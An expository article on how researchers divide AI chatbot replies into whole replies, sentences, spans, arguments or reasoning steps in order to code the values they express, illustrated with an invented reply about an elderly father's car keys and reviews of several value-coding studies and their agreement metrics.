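# Dividing AI replies into sentences, spans or claims to code the values they express

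## Why a reply is divided before its values are coded

Value coding is the practice of labelling a text with the values it supports or opposes, according to written rules. It is a form of content analysis, an older social-science method for sorting and counting what newspapers, speeches and interviews contain. Researchers now apply it to the replies of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because people ask these systems questions with no single right answer, such as whether to change jobs or what to do about an ageing parent. A reply to such a question often supports several values at once. To measure how much of the reply supports each value, researchers must first decide what to count.

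Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot whether to take the car keys from an 81-year-old father, and the chatbot replies:

> The decision is his. Start by asking him how he feels about driving. If he wants to continue, respect that, but ask him to take a road test, an eye exam and a medication review. Reaction time slows with age.

The reply involves two competing values. Autonomy means the father's freedom to decide for himself, and safety means protecting him and other people on the road from injury. The opening sentence plainly favours autonomy. The third is harder to classify because the AI tells the user to respect the father's wish and then adds three checks, any of which might end his driving. In the last sentence, the AI states a fact about ageing without mentioning either value, but almost all readers would see which one it supports. Most people would probably agree that the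 reply serves both values, but they would find it much harder to agree on how much it serves each.

### Values, codes and units

Researchers who code AI text define values differently. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a value as any normative, rather than empirical, consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. The study infers values from what the model writes and makes no claim about its inner workings. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025), which tests whether models hold steady positions on public controversies, uses a definition closer to human psychology, in which values are beliefs about what is essential, right or worthwhile, and they motivate behaviour. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) treats values as behavioural traits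 that can show in text, such as empathy or curiosity.

These differences affect how a coder treats "Reaction time slows with age", an empirical statement in the reply about the keys. In their instructions for extracting values from questions, Gupta and colleagues warn that merely stating that something exists does not indicate a value. A coder who applied that warning to the reply could assign the sentence no value. Huang and colleagues borrow from economics the idea of revealed preference, that choices show priorities, and look for values in a model's framing as well as in its declarations. On that view, the chatbot's choice of this fact from the many available about elderly drivers is a sign of concern for safety.

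A value code records the decision that a piece of text supports or opposes a particular value. That piece of text is called the unit. It can be a whole conversation, a reply, a sentence, a marked stretch of words (a span), or a short standalone statement that a model has rewritten from the original (an atomic claim). A unit can have codes for two values, as the third sentence of the example does, or for none.

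### Dividing, coding and combining

Measuring the values a reply expresses takes three steps: dividing the text into units, coding each unit, and combining the codes into a result. A single model prompt can do the first two together, which makes it easy to forget that they are separate decisions and can go wrong separately.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the instruction files that software projects write for AI programming assistants, lists segmentation and coding as separate tasks for its models. After looking at early output, the researchers stopped dividing the files by syntax and switched to units of meaning, which they call semantic statements. Human checks supported the extraction of statements in the reviewed sample but gave much weaker support to some of the labels, and the researchers treat the subject categories as products of the model.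 They could not have told which task was weaker if they had checked only a final table of counts.

Researchers can also code a reply in small units and still let coders read each unit in context. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond when a user's question contains a factual error, human annotators labelled one line of a reply at a time, with the rest of the reply shown in grey.

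Combining the codes also involves a choice. One common measure is the value share, which is the number of codes given to one value divided by the number of all value codes in the reply. A researcher might prefer to weight each code by the number of words in its unit, or to record only whether a value appears. Two coders can agree about what the third sentence of the example means and still report different value shares because they divided it differently. One might give the sentence a single code for safety, while the other gives it three, one each for the road test, the eye exam and the medication review.

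### Coding without dividing

The largest studies of values in AI replies do not divide the replies before coding them. Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations that users held with Claude over one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, then had a Claude model read each conversation and list the values that the assistant expressed or demonstrated. They prompted the model to look for four signs: the assistant endorses the user's values, promotes values through its own choices and framing, introduces considerations that the user had not raised, or redirects a request. The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by either a comma-separated list of values, each one to four words long, or "none". The unit coded is therefore everything the assistant wrote in a conversation, which is even larger than a reply.

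In one of their worked cases, a user twice pressed a chatbot to declare currency trading forbidden under Islamic law, and the chatbot twice set out the differing views of scholars and recommended consulting one. The extracted values were epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. This list describes the conversation sensibly, but it doesn't show where or how often each value appears, or which of the four mattered most.

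A coder who followed the same instructions for the reply about the keys would list something like "personal autonomy" and "safety", and perhaps "respect" or "practical guidance". If the chatbot had written one sentence about the father's right to decide and ten about crash statistics, the list would still include both autonomy and safety.

The same information is lost when the researchers add up their lists. Huang and colleagues sorted 3,307 distinct values into five families, and they report that protective values, which include safety, make up 13.9% of all value expressions, and personal values, which include autonomy, 11.1%. These percentages measure how often values are listed, not how much of the replies they take up, so a conversation in which safety takes up half a sentence can contribute as much to the protective total as one that deals with nothing else. This hardly matters for finding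 out which values appear in a week of traffic, but it would mislead someone who read the figures as the amount of advice devoted to safety.

Human reviewers found that the extracted AI values matched their own judgement in 98.8% of 80 conversations. They had to think of the values they would have named, then check whether the list covered them and whether the model's reasoning inferred too much or too little. The result is good evidence that the lists capture which values are present, though Huang and colleagues did not measure how far the reviewers agreed with one another. The lists do not record the proportions of those values, so the result provides no evidence about them.

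VAL-Bench gives its coder a fixed list of values to check for, rather than having it name the values itself. Gupta and colleagues built about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections on controversies. In each pair, a model has to defend opposite sides of one issue, and the main score measures whether its two answers agree. In a second analysis, the researchers first extracted the values that each prompt invites, more than 34,000 from 22,950 prompts. A model then marked each of those values true or false, depending on whether the response acknowledges or demonstrates it, and briefly described how the value appears.

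Under their rule, if a response mentions a value or treats it as relevant, even as one consideration among several, the coder must count this as support "regardless of whether other priorities are emphasized elsewhere in the response". If the list of values includes autonomy and safety, the coder would mark the reply about the keys as supporting both. The coder would also mark both for a much blunter reply, such as "His independence matters, but take the keys today", even though it acknowledges autonomy in order to override it.

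Counting even passing mentions of a value suits the analysis that Gupta and colleagues do next. For each value, they compare the number of responses that demonstrate it with the number expected from the prompts, to find values that a model expresses more or less often than expected. They also divide the total of demonstrated values by the total of expected ones to get a value demonstration rate, which measures how readily a model expresses values at all. Each response adds at most one to the count for any value. Asking coders to decide which value came first would make their task harder and leave more room for dispute. But the resulting counts don't distinguish a response that relies heavily on a value from one that mentions it briefly.

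Anthropic has continued to code conversations without dividing them. For *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, a Claude-based tool marked each of 339 values as present or absent in each of 309,815 conversations. The researchers then reduced the marks to four axes, based on which values tend to occur together. One axis runs from deference, with values such as respect for preferences, to caution, with values such as harm reduction, which is close to the conflict over the car keys. A conversation's place on an axis does express a kind of balance, but it depends on which labels are present and not on how much text is behind each one, so ten sentences of warning that all fall under "harm reduction" still produce one mark.

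*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used graded scales to score whole replies. Ten models responded to dilemmas that set one value against another, and a judge model, GPT-4o, scored each reply on the two values involved. One scale, from 1 to 6, measures how closely the writer of the text resembles a person for whom the value is a core guiding principle. The other runs from −2, for rejection of the value, to +2, for strong defence of it. The judge's scores correlated with those of human raters about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other.

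These scores hold more information than a mark for presence. They would distinguish the original reply, which affirms the father's freedom with some reservations, from one that dismissed it. But they measure how strongly a reply endorses each value. The judge scores each value on its own, so a reply can earn +1 for both the father's self-direction and his security, and a single emphatic sentence can justify a +2 in a reply that is mostly about something else. A researcher could instead ask the judge to estimate the percentages directly. That would be quick, but a second reader who disagreed with "60% autonomy" would have no list of which passages the judge had assigned to autonomy and which to safety.

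### What the whole reply keeps

Coding a reply as a whole keeps the context of each sentence, which any division may lose. "Respect that" is meaningless unless the reader knows that "that" is the father's wish to go on driving. The remark about reaction time bears on safety because the question was about an elderly driver, but it would not in a biology lesson. Division may also miss values that are expressed by the arrangement of a reply and not by any single part. Huang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shows fairness by presenting several perspectives on a controversy without ever stating that fairness is its aim. If that reply is divided into sentences, each may look like plain description, or even like advocacy for one side. In the reply about the keys, the advice to begin by asking the father how he feels comes before any mention of tests, and that order itself shows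 respect for him.

The second advantage is lower cost. A model can code every value in one reading, and it need not be an expensive model. Arora and colleagues ran the prompt from *Values in the Wild* with Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, an openly available model they chose partly for its speed, on the preferred and rejected responses in four large datasets. The model coded empathy in 66,509 responses.

Arora and colleagues then had people check 100 examples for each of 15 values. On average, the annotators confirmed the target value in about 77% of cases, but the rate ranged from 99% for violence to 38% for empathy. The researchers suspect that annotators overlook empathy because they expect it of every chatbot. Even deciding whether a value is present can therefore be hard, and dividing a reply into pieces does not solve that problem.

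Dividing a reply adds work. Coding four sentences for two values takes eight decisions instead of the two needed for the whole reply, and someone must first draw the boundaries and justify them. *Pushback in a Haystack* used a model to find candidate lines and gave people only a sample of those, because the researchers judged that annotating entire replies by hand would take too much time and mental effort. A study that asks which values occur across several hundred thousand conversations has little reason to divide replies. A study of the balance between values within a reply has more reason to do so. If a new version of a chatbot still opened with "The decision is his" but spent the rest of its answer on the dangers of elderly driving, whole-reply labels could show autonomy and safety as present in both versions, leaving the shift unrecorded.

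## Sentences and spans as units

To record a shift like that, researchers have to identify which parts of the reply support autonomy and which support safety. Sentences are an obvious unit because a program can find most of them without analyzing the text's meaning. Spans take more work because a coder has to decide where each one begins and ends, but they show which words each code is based on.

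### Splitting a reply into sentences

A sentence splitter first finds the characters that can end a sentence, mainly full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It then decides which of them do, because the full stop in "Dr. Lee" or "2.5 mg" does not end a sentence. A simple splitter checks a list of abbreviations and looks for a capital letter after the space. More advanced splitters are models trained on text in which people marked the sentence ends. Finally, the program cuts the text and numbers the pieces, so that researchers can trace each code back to its place in the reply.

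The reply about the car keys splits cleanly into four sentences. But chatbots often answer in lists, and the third sentence could just as well have looked like this:

> If he wants to continue, respect that, but ask him to take:
> - a road test
> - an eye exam
> - a medication review

A splitter that cuts at every line break turns this list into four units. A coder who saw only the words "an eye exam" would not see a recommendation and would have no reason to code safety. A splitter that looks only for punctuation finds no sentence end in the list, so it may join all four lines to the next sentence.

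The line above a list can also reverse what the items mean. If that line were "He doesn't need any of these yet:", the same three tests would become part of an argument for leaving the father alone.

Researchers can keep the list and its introduction together as one unit, repeat the introduction in front of each item, or let coders see the introduction while they code the items one by one. The first rule gives the list one code for safety, and the other two give it three. Keeping the list whole means the count stays the same whether the chatbot wrote prose or bullets, but it works badly for a long list whose items support different values.

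The heading "Safety first" states a priority more plainly than most sentences do, though it isn't a sentence itself. If coders count it, they may code the same value twice, once for the heading and once for the text beneath, but if they drop it, they may lose the clearest sign of the reply's main priority. Some fragments are easy to code, such as "His call", which means the same as "The decision is his". But if the chatbot had added "Within reason.", the splitter would produce a unit that means nothing by itself and qualifies the one before it. Numbered lists can also cause errors, because a splitter may treat the full stop after "1" as the end of a sentence.

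### What sentence coding finds in news and manifestos

The best-known collection of sentences coded for values consists of edited prose, which causes fewer of these problems. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) describe 2,648 news articles and excerpts from party manifestos in nine languages, which they believe is the largest dataset of its kind. Touché, a series of competitions in the computer analysis of arguments, used it for a contest in 2024.

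The coders used 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The contest's web page, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, defines each value. In the reply about the keys, autonomy corresponds to "Self-direction: action", the freedom to determine one's own actions. The father's safety falls under "Security: personal", which covers individuals, family and friends, while the safety of other road users falls under "Security: societal".

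The sentence labels in this corpus were derived from labelled spans. Sixty-six experts on values read the texts and marked 43,248 spans, and curators with long experience in the field settled disagreements. A program called Trankit then split the texts into sentences, and each sentence received the labels of the spans within it. If a span covered several sentences, each one got its label. One judgement could therefore produce two or three sentence labels, and the label on a long sentence might be based on only a few of its words.

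*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports an average of 0.58 value labels per sentence in the corpus's training set, which contains 44,758 sentences. Of these sentences, 48.5% have no value label and 5.9% have more than one. Sentences with at least one label have an average of 1.13, according to *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026). The most common value, Security: societal, appears in 8.6% of sentences, and the rarest, Humility, appears in 0.24%.

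To save their experts' time, Scharfbillig and colleagues had the leaders of each language group choose news articles that seemed likely to express values. Many of the sentences still expressed none. If half the sentences in articles chosen this way are neutral, a sentence coder should expect many neutral sentences in chatbot replies too, though the proportion may differ.

Few sentences were coded with two values, partly because of the coding rules. Scharfbillig and colleagues allowed several values per sentence where each was clearly present, but they trained coders to look for one dominant value in doubtful cases and to prefer values stated directly over values implied. This makes coders more consistent but removes some of the evidence needed to study competing values. In the third sentence of the reply about the keys, the words "respect that" express autonomy directly, whereas the three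 tests serve safety without mentioning it. A coder who strictly preferred direct statements might record autonomy and leave safety out.

### Attained and constrained values

Each label in the corpus also records whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. Touché defines a value as attained if what the sentence describes will help to fulfil it, and constrained if it gets in the way. The coding guidelines give "We need to do more to protect the environment" as an example of attainment. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, explain that the sentence calls for action to help the natural environment. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024), in *Touché 2024*, use a sentence about a defence budget that went out of control as an example of constraint for the value "Power: resources". When coders can't tell which applies, the dataset scores both attained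 and constrained at 0.5.

These labels do not show whether a reply supports or opposes a value. "Reaction time slows with age" describes a threat to safety, so a coder would probably mark security as constrained, even though the chatbot mentions the fact to argue for safety. The same thing happens in politics, where Scharfbillig and colleagues found that most values appeared more often as attained but security more often as constrained, perhaps because politicians and journalists tend to invoke it by describing dangers. Someone measuring the balance of a reply could count both labels as signs that the value is present, as Yeste and Rosso do, but would then need another label for the side that the reply takes.

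### How well models detect values in sentences

Models are much better at detecting that a sentence expresses some value than at identifying which one. Researchers usually measure this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the labels a model assigns are correct) with recall (how many of the correct labels it finds). In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, to detect whether any value was present, and it scored about 0.73. On the 19 separate values, its macro-F1 was 0.282. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each value, so rare values count as much as common ones. Adjusting the probability threshold for assigning a label raised the score to 0.315, and combining several models raised it to 0.332.

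The study that gave the label counts reports similar results. Newer versions of DeBERTa scored 0.242 and 0.260 when they saw only the sentence, and both scored higher when they also saw the rest of the document. Three general-purpose models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large, scored between 0.198 and 0.215 with only instructions and definitions and no training on the corpus. Yeste and Rosso describe these three models' scores as a floor, and all three are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

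Broader categories are easier to detect. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) grouped the 19 values into larger families and reached a macro-F1 of 0.58 on the easiest pair, growth against self-protection. A researcher who only needs to separate autonomy from safety therefore has an easier task than one who must distinguish all 19 values.

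But a model may still detect one value better than the other. The leading entry in the 2024 contest averaged 0.39, with 0.27 for Self-direction: action, 0.42 for Security: personal and 0.49 for Security: societal. A value share based on its labels would be less reliable for autonomy than for safety, even if the model treated every sentence the same way.

About 90% of the sentences come from news articles, and none come from AI replies. In the English version that Yeste and Rosso used, about 14% of the sentences were originally in English and the rest were machine-translated. News articles report what ministers and companies did, while a chatbot often tells one person what to do next. According to Touché's definitions, Security: personal will seldom appear in the corpus because it requires talk of individuals and their families, which is what the question about the car keys concerns. The scores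 show that detecting values sentence by sentence is hard, but they do not measure how accurate it would be on a chatbot's advice.

### What a sentence label hides

A correct sentence label may still leave out much of what the sentence expresses. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied evaluative language, the words speakers use to express feelings and opinions. Twenty-four linguistics students coded transcripts of TED talks for three kinds of evaluation: affect (emotions), judgement (of people's character or behaviour) and appreciation (of things). The researchers had noticed that coders struggled to decide where an evaluative expression began and ended, so they asked the students to label whole sentences.

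Coding whole sentences avoided arguments about boundaries, but other disagreements remained. One example in the guidelines is "Despite everything, she stood tall and smiled." The smile is an explicit sign of emotion, while the whole sentence implies that the woman is strong or brave. Coders could choose more than one label, but they were asked to code the sentence's overall meaning and could not mark which evaluation was explicit and which was implied. Two student coders could therefore appear to disagree when each had coded a different part of the meaning.

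Long sentences produced a similar result. In one talk, the speaker says that biologists get furious with him for a claim, because there is absolutely no evidence yet for life beyond Earth. One student coded affect because of "furious", while the other coded judgement and appreciation because of "absolutely". Each missed the evaluation in the other clause. Even a coder who chose all three labels would not have recorded which words each label applied to. Imamovic and colleagues suggest dividing such sentences into clauses before coding them, as manifesto researchers have long done with "quasi-sentences".

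Some of the disagreement had simpler causes. The coders were students, none of them native English speakers, and they had no chance to discuss their codes after each round. But better coders would still face the problem in the examples, because a label attached to a whole sentence can't show that two evaluations are in different parts of it.

The third sentence about the car keys also combines an explicit value with an implied one. Splitting it at "but" would separate the two fairly well, though the clause about safety would still express a little respect for his autonomy, because it tells the user to "ask him" to take the tests, not to make him take them.

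### Marking spans

Spans let a coder mark only the words that matter. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, define a span annotation as a start position, an end position and a category, with an optional reason. Spans can overlap, and any amount of text can remain unmarked. One reasonable coding of the reply about the keys is as follows:

| Sentence | Codes for the sentence | Marked spans |
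|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | "The decision is his" (autonomy) |
| 2 | Autonomy | "asking him how he feels" (autonomy) |
| 3 | Autonomy, safety | "respect that" (autonomy); "ask him to take a road test, an eye exam and a medication review" (safety) |
| 4 | Safety | "Reaction time slows with age" (safety) |

Both methods give three codes for autonomy and two for safety here, but the spans also show that safety takes up most of the third sentence. Another coder might leave the second sentence unmarked, because asking about someone's feelings is ordinary politeness. Kasner and colleagues point out that spans are poorly suited to marking omissions and overall style. In this reply, putting the father's feelings before the tests shows respect, but there are no particular words expressing that respect for a coder to mark.

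Two coders can disagree about whether to mark anything, where the span should begin and end, and which label it deserves. This makes agreement harder to measure. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two coders, requires both to have judged the same fixed list of units, and with spans no such list exists. Kasner and colleagues therefore calculate how many characters the spans share. Precision is the proportion of one coder's span that the other coder also marked, recall is the same proportion in the opposite direction, and F1 combines them:

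F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one coder marks "respect that" (12 characters) and a second marks "If he wants to continue, respect that" (37 characters), both for autonomy. The first span lies entirely inside the second, so precision is 1, but it covers only 12 of the 37 characters, so recall is 0.32. The F1 score is 0.49, although the coders agree about what the sentence means. If the second coder had labelled the span as safety, the "hard" F1 score, which requires matching labels, would fall to zero, while the "soft" score would stay at 0.49. Kasner and colleagues also use gamma, which finds the best pairing of the two coders' spans and penalises differences in both position and category. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and can fall below zero.

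Boundaries and labels can also affect each other. In a text about school bus drivers, an expert coding for Scharfbillig and colleagues marked a promise of more qualified drivers and labelled it "Universalism: concern", the value of protecting all people. Another expert began the span earlier, with a clause about safety-critical test requirements, and chose "Security: societal". Each label fits the words its coder marked.

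Scharfbillig and colleagues measured how consistently experts chose the same label when at least half the words in their spans overlapped. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 when they were merged into ten. Both scores are below the minimum of 0.667 that researchers often look for. Across language groups, alpha ranged from 0.34 for German to 0.68 for Greek, with English at 0.37. These figures cover only passages that both experts marked, so they leave out disagreements about whether a passage expressed any value. Accepting partial overlap instead of identical boundaries roughly doubled the number of spans that could be compared but changed alpha by only about 0.02, so exact boundaries mattered little to whether experts who had marked roughly the same passage chose the same value.

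### Models as span coders

Kasner and colleagues compared six language models with human coders at finding errors in short texts written from data (such as weather forecasts), errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. Their dataset contains more than 40,000 annotations by people and models. They describe the agreement between people and models as moderate overall.

The propaganda task is the closest to value coding, because coders had to interpret the text without a source to check it against and choose among 18 categories. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached a gamma of 0.16 with the human annotations, while the experts who first coded those articles reached 0.31 with one another before settling their differences. Models often marked the same passage as a person but labeled it differently. On the texts written from data, the strongest models agreed with paid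 online workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another.

Low agreement did not always mean that the models were wrong. The researchers checked 216 of the models' annotations by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one, and judged 49.5% correct. They also checked 108 human annotations, all from the task of checking texts written from data, and judged 45.3% correct. Even the model annotations they judged correct shared only 24% of their characters with human spans of the same category, or 51% if the category didn't have to match. A single set of human spans is therefore a poor answer key, because a model can lose points for marking a real error that the human coder overlooked.

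In a newer study of translation, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared four models with human coders on two public datasets and found that people still agreed better with one another than with models. They counted two spans as matching if they shared at least one character. On the first dataset, human coders reached an F1 of 0.51 with each other, and the models reached 0.39 to 0.44 with the humans. On the second, the figures were 0.45 for humans and 0.30 to 0.31 for models. A few types of error were exceptions. Results for overall quality scores were mixed, and for certain languages some models agreed with people better than people agreed among themselves.

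The models did especially badly on minor errors. On the first dataset, their F1 for these was 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 between humans. If the same holds for values, models would find "The decision is his" more reliably than the hint of autonomy in "ask him", though neither study tested this. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed. The human scores don't depend on the models, and they show that trained coders often mark different words, even when the rule for counting a match is very generous.

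Almaghout and colleagues found a problem relevant to any project that asks a model for spans. They had the models give both the text and the position of each span, and for every model, at least 80% of the positions pointed to different words from the ones it had quoted. They searched for the quoted text instead and took the first match. That works for "respect that", which occurs once in the reply about the keys, but "him" occurs twice, so the first match could put a code in the wrong sentence.

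## Arguments and reasoning steps as units

Researchers can also divide a reply by what each passage does. A unit might then be a reason together with the advice it supports, or one step in working out an answer. In the reply about the car keys, the three tests and the remark that reactions slow with age are in separate sentences, but they form one argument because the remark gives a reason to ask him to take the tests. In the same way, "The decision is his" supports the advice to respect his wishes. A coder who counted arguments would probably find two, one for each value.

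### Extracting arguments from a reply

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied whether models show the same value preferences in short answers as in long ones. They tested five small open models, including Llama 3 8B, before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences. Each model had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each question. Some questions came from DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, and the others from a set of 63 survey questions on subjects such as crime and automation.

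GPT-4o then picked out the arguments. Its instructions were to ignore the text's overall stance, and they included two worked examples. One is an eight-sentence passage about whether private citizens should fly drones near crime scenes. The correct output has two arguments of three sentences each, one about help for the emergency services and the other about privacy. It leaves out the opening and closing sentences, which only say that opinions differ. The argument about the emergency services goes from the claim that drones would help, to the information they could gather, to quicker response times. Someone coding sentence by sentence would have to judge those three points separately.

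Disregarding the stance makes sense when it only agrees or disagrees with a survey question. In a reply giving advice, the stance can itself express a value. If GPT-4o treated "The decision is his" as the chatbot's stance, it would drop the clearest statement of autonomy in the reply and keep the whole argument for the tests.

GPT-4o received a second prompt to choose five values for each argument from a list of 301. In one published example, a friend keeps eating the user's food without asking. The argument is that everyone deserves respect for their space and belongings, and that confronting the friend upholds the user's autonomy. GPT-4o assigned it the values of respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property. These overlap so much that a coder with a shorter list might have recorded only one or two. A fixed quota also forces the coder to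 find extra values in an argument that expresses only one.

An argument can contain its own rebuttal. Nair and Wang found that models tended to write more specific arguments for the values they preferred less. To find out why, they looked at examples from Qwen2 7B, which ranked respect and trust above avoiding conflict. When it argued for letting a friend's behaviour continue, it mentioned forgiveness and a less confrontational approach, then objected that these could erode respect and trust over time. A list of the values in that passage would include both sides without showing which one the model favoured.

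### Scoring a value by its first appearance

To turn the coded arguments into preferences, Nair and Wang looked at how early each value appears. For every reply that contains the value, they divided the number of the first argument expressing it by the total number of arguments. They then averaged the results and put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means a stronger preference:

preference = −average (position of first argument with the value / number of arguments)

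If privacy first appears in the third of ten arguments in one reply and in the fifth of ten in another, its positions are 0.3 and 0.5, and its score is −0.4.

This score measures how early a value appears in a reply, so a value that appears only in the first argument scores as high as one that appears in all ten. The average covers only replies that mention the value, so a value that comes up in three replies, always first, outranks one that comes second in every reply. The quota of five values also affects the score, because a doubtful fifth value in the opening argument gets the same position as that argument's main value.

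For the short answers, the models chose between two actions. DailyDilemmas lists the values behind each action, and Nair and Wang rated those values with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in team games. Each choice raised the ratings of the chosen action's values and lowered those of the rejected action's values.

The preferences from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long answers, whether the long answers had 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Alignment raised the correlation modestly. Preferences from the three lengths of long answer also correlated weakly with one another. Those from 10 and 20 arguments were the closest, especially on the everyday dilemmas. Correlations between lengths were generally lower on the survey questions, where alignment did not reliably improve them.

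The weak match between short and long answers is hard to interpret because the two sets of preferences were measured differently, one using the values that DailyDilemmas attaches to an action and the other using the values that GPT-4o found in an argument. The comparison between lengths is fairer, since the extraction and scoring were the same throughout, but some of the variation is still random. When Nair and Wang sampled ten replies of the same length to each question, the order of values varied between samples, particularly for OLMo 7B.

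The prompt also limits what the study can show about ordinary replies, because it told the models to begin with arguments for the action they agreed with and to let the order reflect their own value preferences. A chatbot giving advice has no such instruction, and may open with something tactful and leave the decisive point until last. If the reply about the keys contains two arguments, autonomy scores −0.5 and safety scores −1, but a reader could reasonably think that the three tests are its main point. The study shows that the order is unstable when models are asked to rank their arguments, but it doesn't establish whether the order of an ordinary reply reveals any preference.

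### Dividing moral reasoning into steps

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used reasoning steps as their units. They gave 1,200 moral scenarios to GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and required exactly four steps in every reply: identify the key moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and integrate the analysis into a judgement.

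Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks for each step. The frameworks are Kantian deontology (duties), act utilitarianism (consequences for everyone's welfare), virtue ethics (character), contractualism (principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and contractarianism (rules that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage). These are theories about what makes an action right, and values such as autonomy or safety could matter under any of them. But a researcher could divide the points among values instead.

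The leading framework in each step is the one with the most points. A reply's drift rate is the proportion of transitions between steps at which the leading framework changes. A four-step reply, for example, has three transitions. The average drift rate ranged from 55.4% for Qwen to 57.7% for GPT-5. Only 16.4–17.8% of replies kept the same leading framework throughout.

These figures depend on the number of steps, which the researchers fixed at four. They chose four after a trial in which six OpenAI models could use as many steps as they needed, and 60.9% of the replies had four. However, the trial prompt suggested a typical range of two to five steps and included a three-step example. Of the 280 four-step replies from GPT-4o, 261 reused the example's labels for their first three steps. GPT-5 used at least five steps in 87.7% of its trial replies, so the main study made it reason in fewer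 steps than it usually chose. A reply with more steps has more opportunities to change its leading framework, so it is probably less likely to keep the same one throughout.

The instructions for each step may also have caused some of the changes. A model told to consider intentions is likely to write about character, and one told to consider several perspectives is likely to compare the effects on different people. Huang, Kwak and An avoided words such as "duties" and "consequences" in the instructions, but they acknowledge that the wording of the third step could have prompted cost-benefit reasoning. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at that step. A change in the leading ethical theory there does not necessarily mean that the model's priorities changed.

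The reply about the keys has four sentences, but they don't correspond to these four steps. To code it by step, a researcher could ask the chatbot to answer again in a fixed format, which would produce a different reply. The researcher could instead look for steps in the finished text, but two coders might well divide it differently.

### Why a leading framework can mislead

In one of the published examples, someone asks another person to pick up the towels on the bathroom floor, and the other replies that there aren't any. GPT-5 had to judge whether this was a reasonable excuse. Its four steps received these points:

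| Step | Duties | Consequences | Character | Reasonable principles | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **35** | 20 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | **30** | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 20 | **35** | 10 |
| 4 | **30** | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The leader changes at every transition, so the drift rate is 100%. In the second step, consequences lead duties by only five points. If the scoring model had given consequences three fewer points and duties three more, duties would have led both of the first two steps and the drift rate would have been 67%.

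Narrow leads like this are common. An even split among the five frameworks would give each 20 of the 100 points. Across all the steps in the study, the leading framework received an average of 36, and it received more than half the points in only 8.1% of steps. The averages for individual frameworks are lower still, because different replies have different leaders. At the third step, utilitarianism came first for all three models with an average of just over 28 points, so labeling that step "utilitarian" would ignore more than two-thirds of the points the scoring model assigned.

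Huang, Kwak and An argue that a leading score near 35 is normal when points are divided five ways and should not count as a weak signal. They also have evidence that their scoring model can detect a clear leader. When they told models to reason only as utilitarians, utilitarianism averaged 76.5 points, and the leader changed at only about 11% of transitions. This suggests that the mixture in the other replies is real, but reducing each mixture to a single winner is harder to justify.

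The top-ranked type of framework can depend on the scoring method. A second method used a slightly different set of frameworks and scored each one separately out of 100, so a high score for one didn't lower the others. Under this method, GPT-5's third step averaged 76 for consequences and 68 for duties. The general pattern remained, and consequences still ranked first in the third step for every model. But the top type of framework changed in three of the twelve combinations of model and step. Llama's opening step, for example, changed from character to duties.

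Human checks don't establish which framework leads a step either. Three annotators divided points for a sample of steps, and their scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's. Cosine similarity compares the proportions in two sets of scores, and 1 means the proportions are identical. But it can be high even when the leading frameworks differ. The first two rows of the table have a similarity of 0.95, although the study counts the transition between them as a change of framework.

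The scoring model's scores also differed from the annotators' judgements on whether such changes of framework made sense. The annotators accepted a change as logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements. The scoring model gave replies an average of about 0.19 out of 1 for justified changes, but this average includes the roughly 17% of replies that didn't change framework and automatically received 1. The replies that did change framework must therefore have scored close to zero on average.

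A researcher can keep all the points instead of picking the highest-scoring category. The reply about the towels averages 27.5 points for duties and 22.5 for consequences over its four steps, and moving three points from one to the other in a single step would change each average by only 0.75.

### Reasons that recur across replies

Both of these methods divide one reply at a time. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared sentences across many replies in *LLM Tropes*, an early study of the reasons models give for political opinions. They asked six models about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, varying the wording and telling the models to answer as particular kinds of people. They then searched about 70,000 open-ended replies for recurring justifications, which they called tropes.

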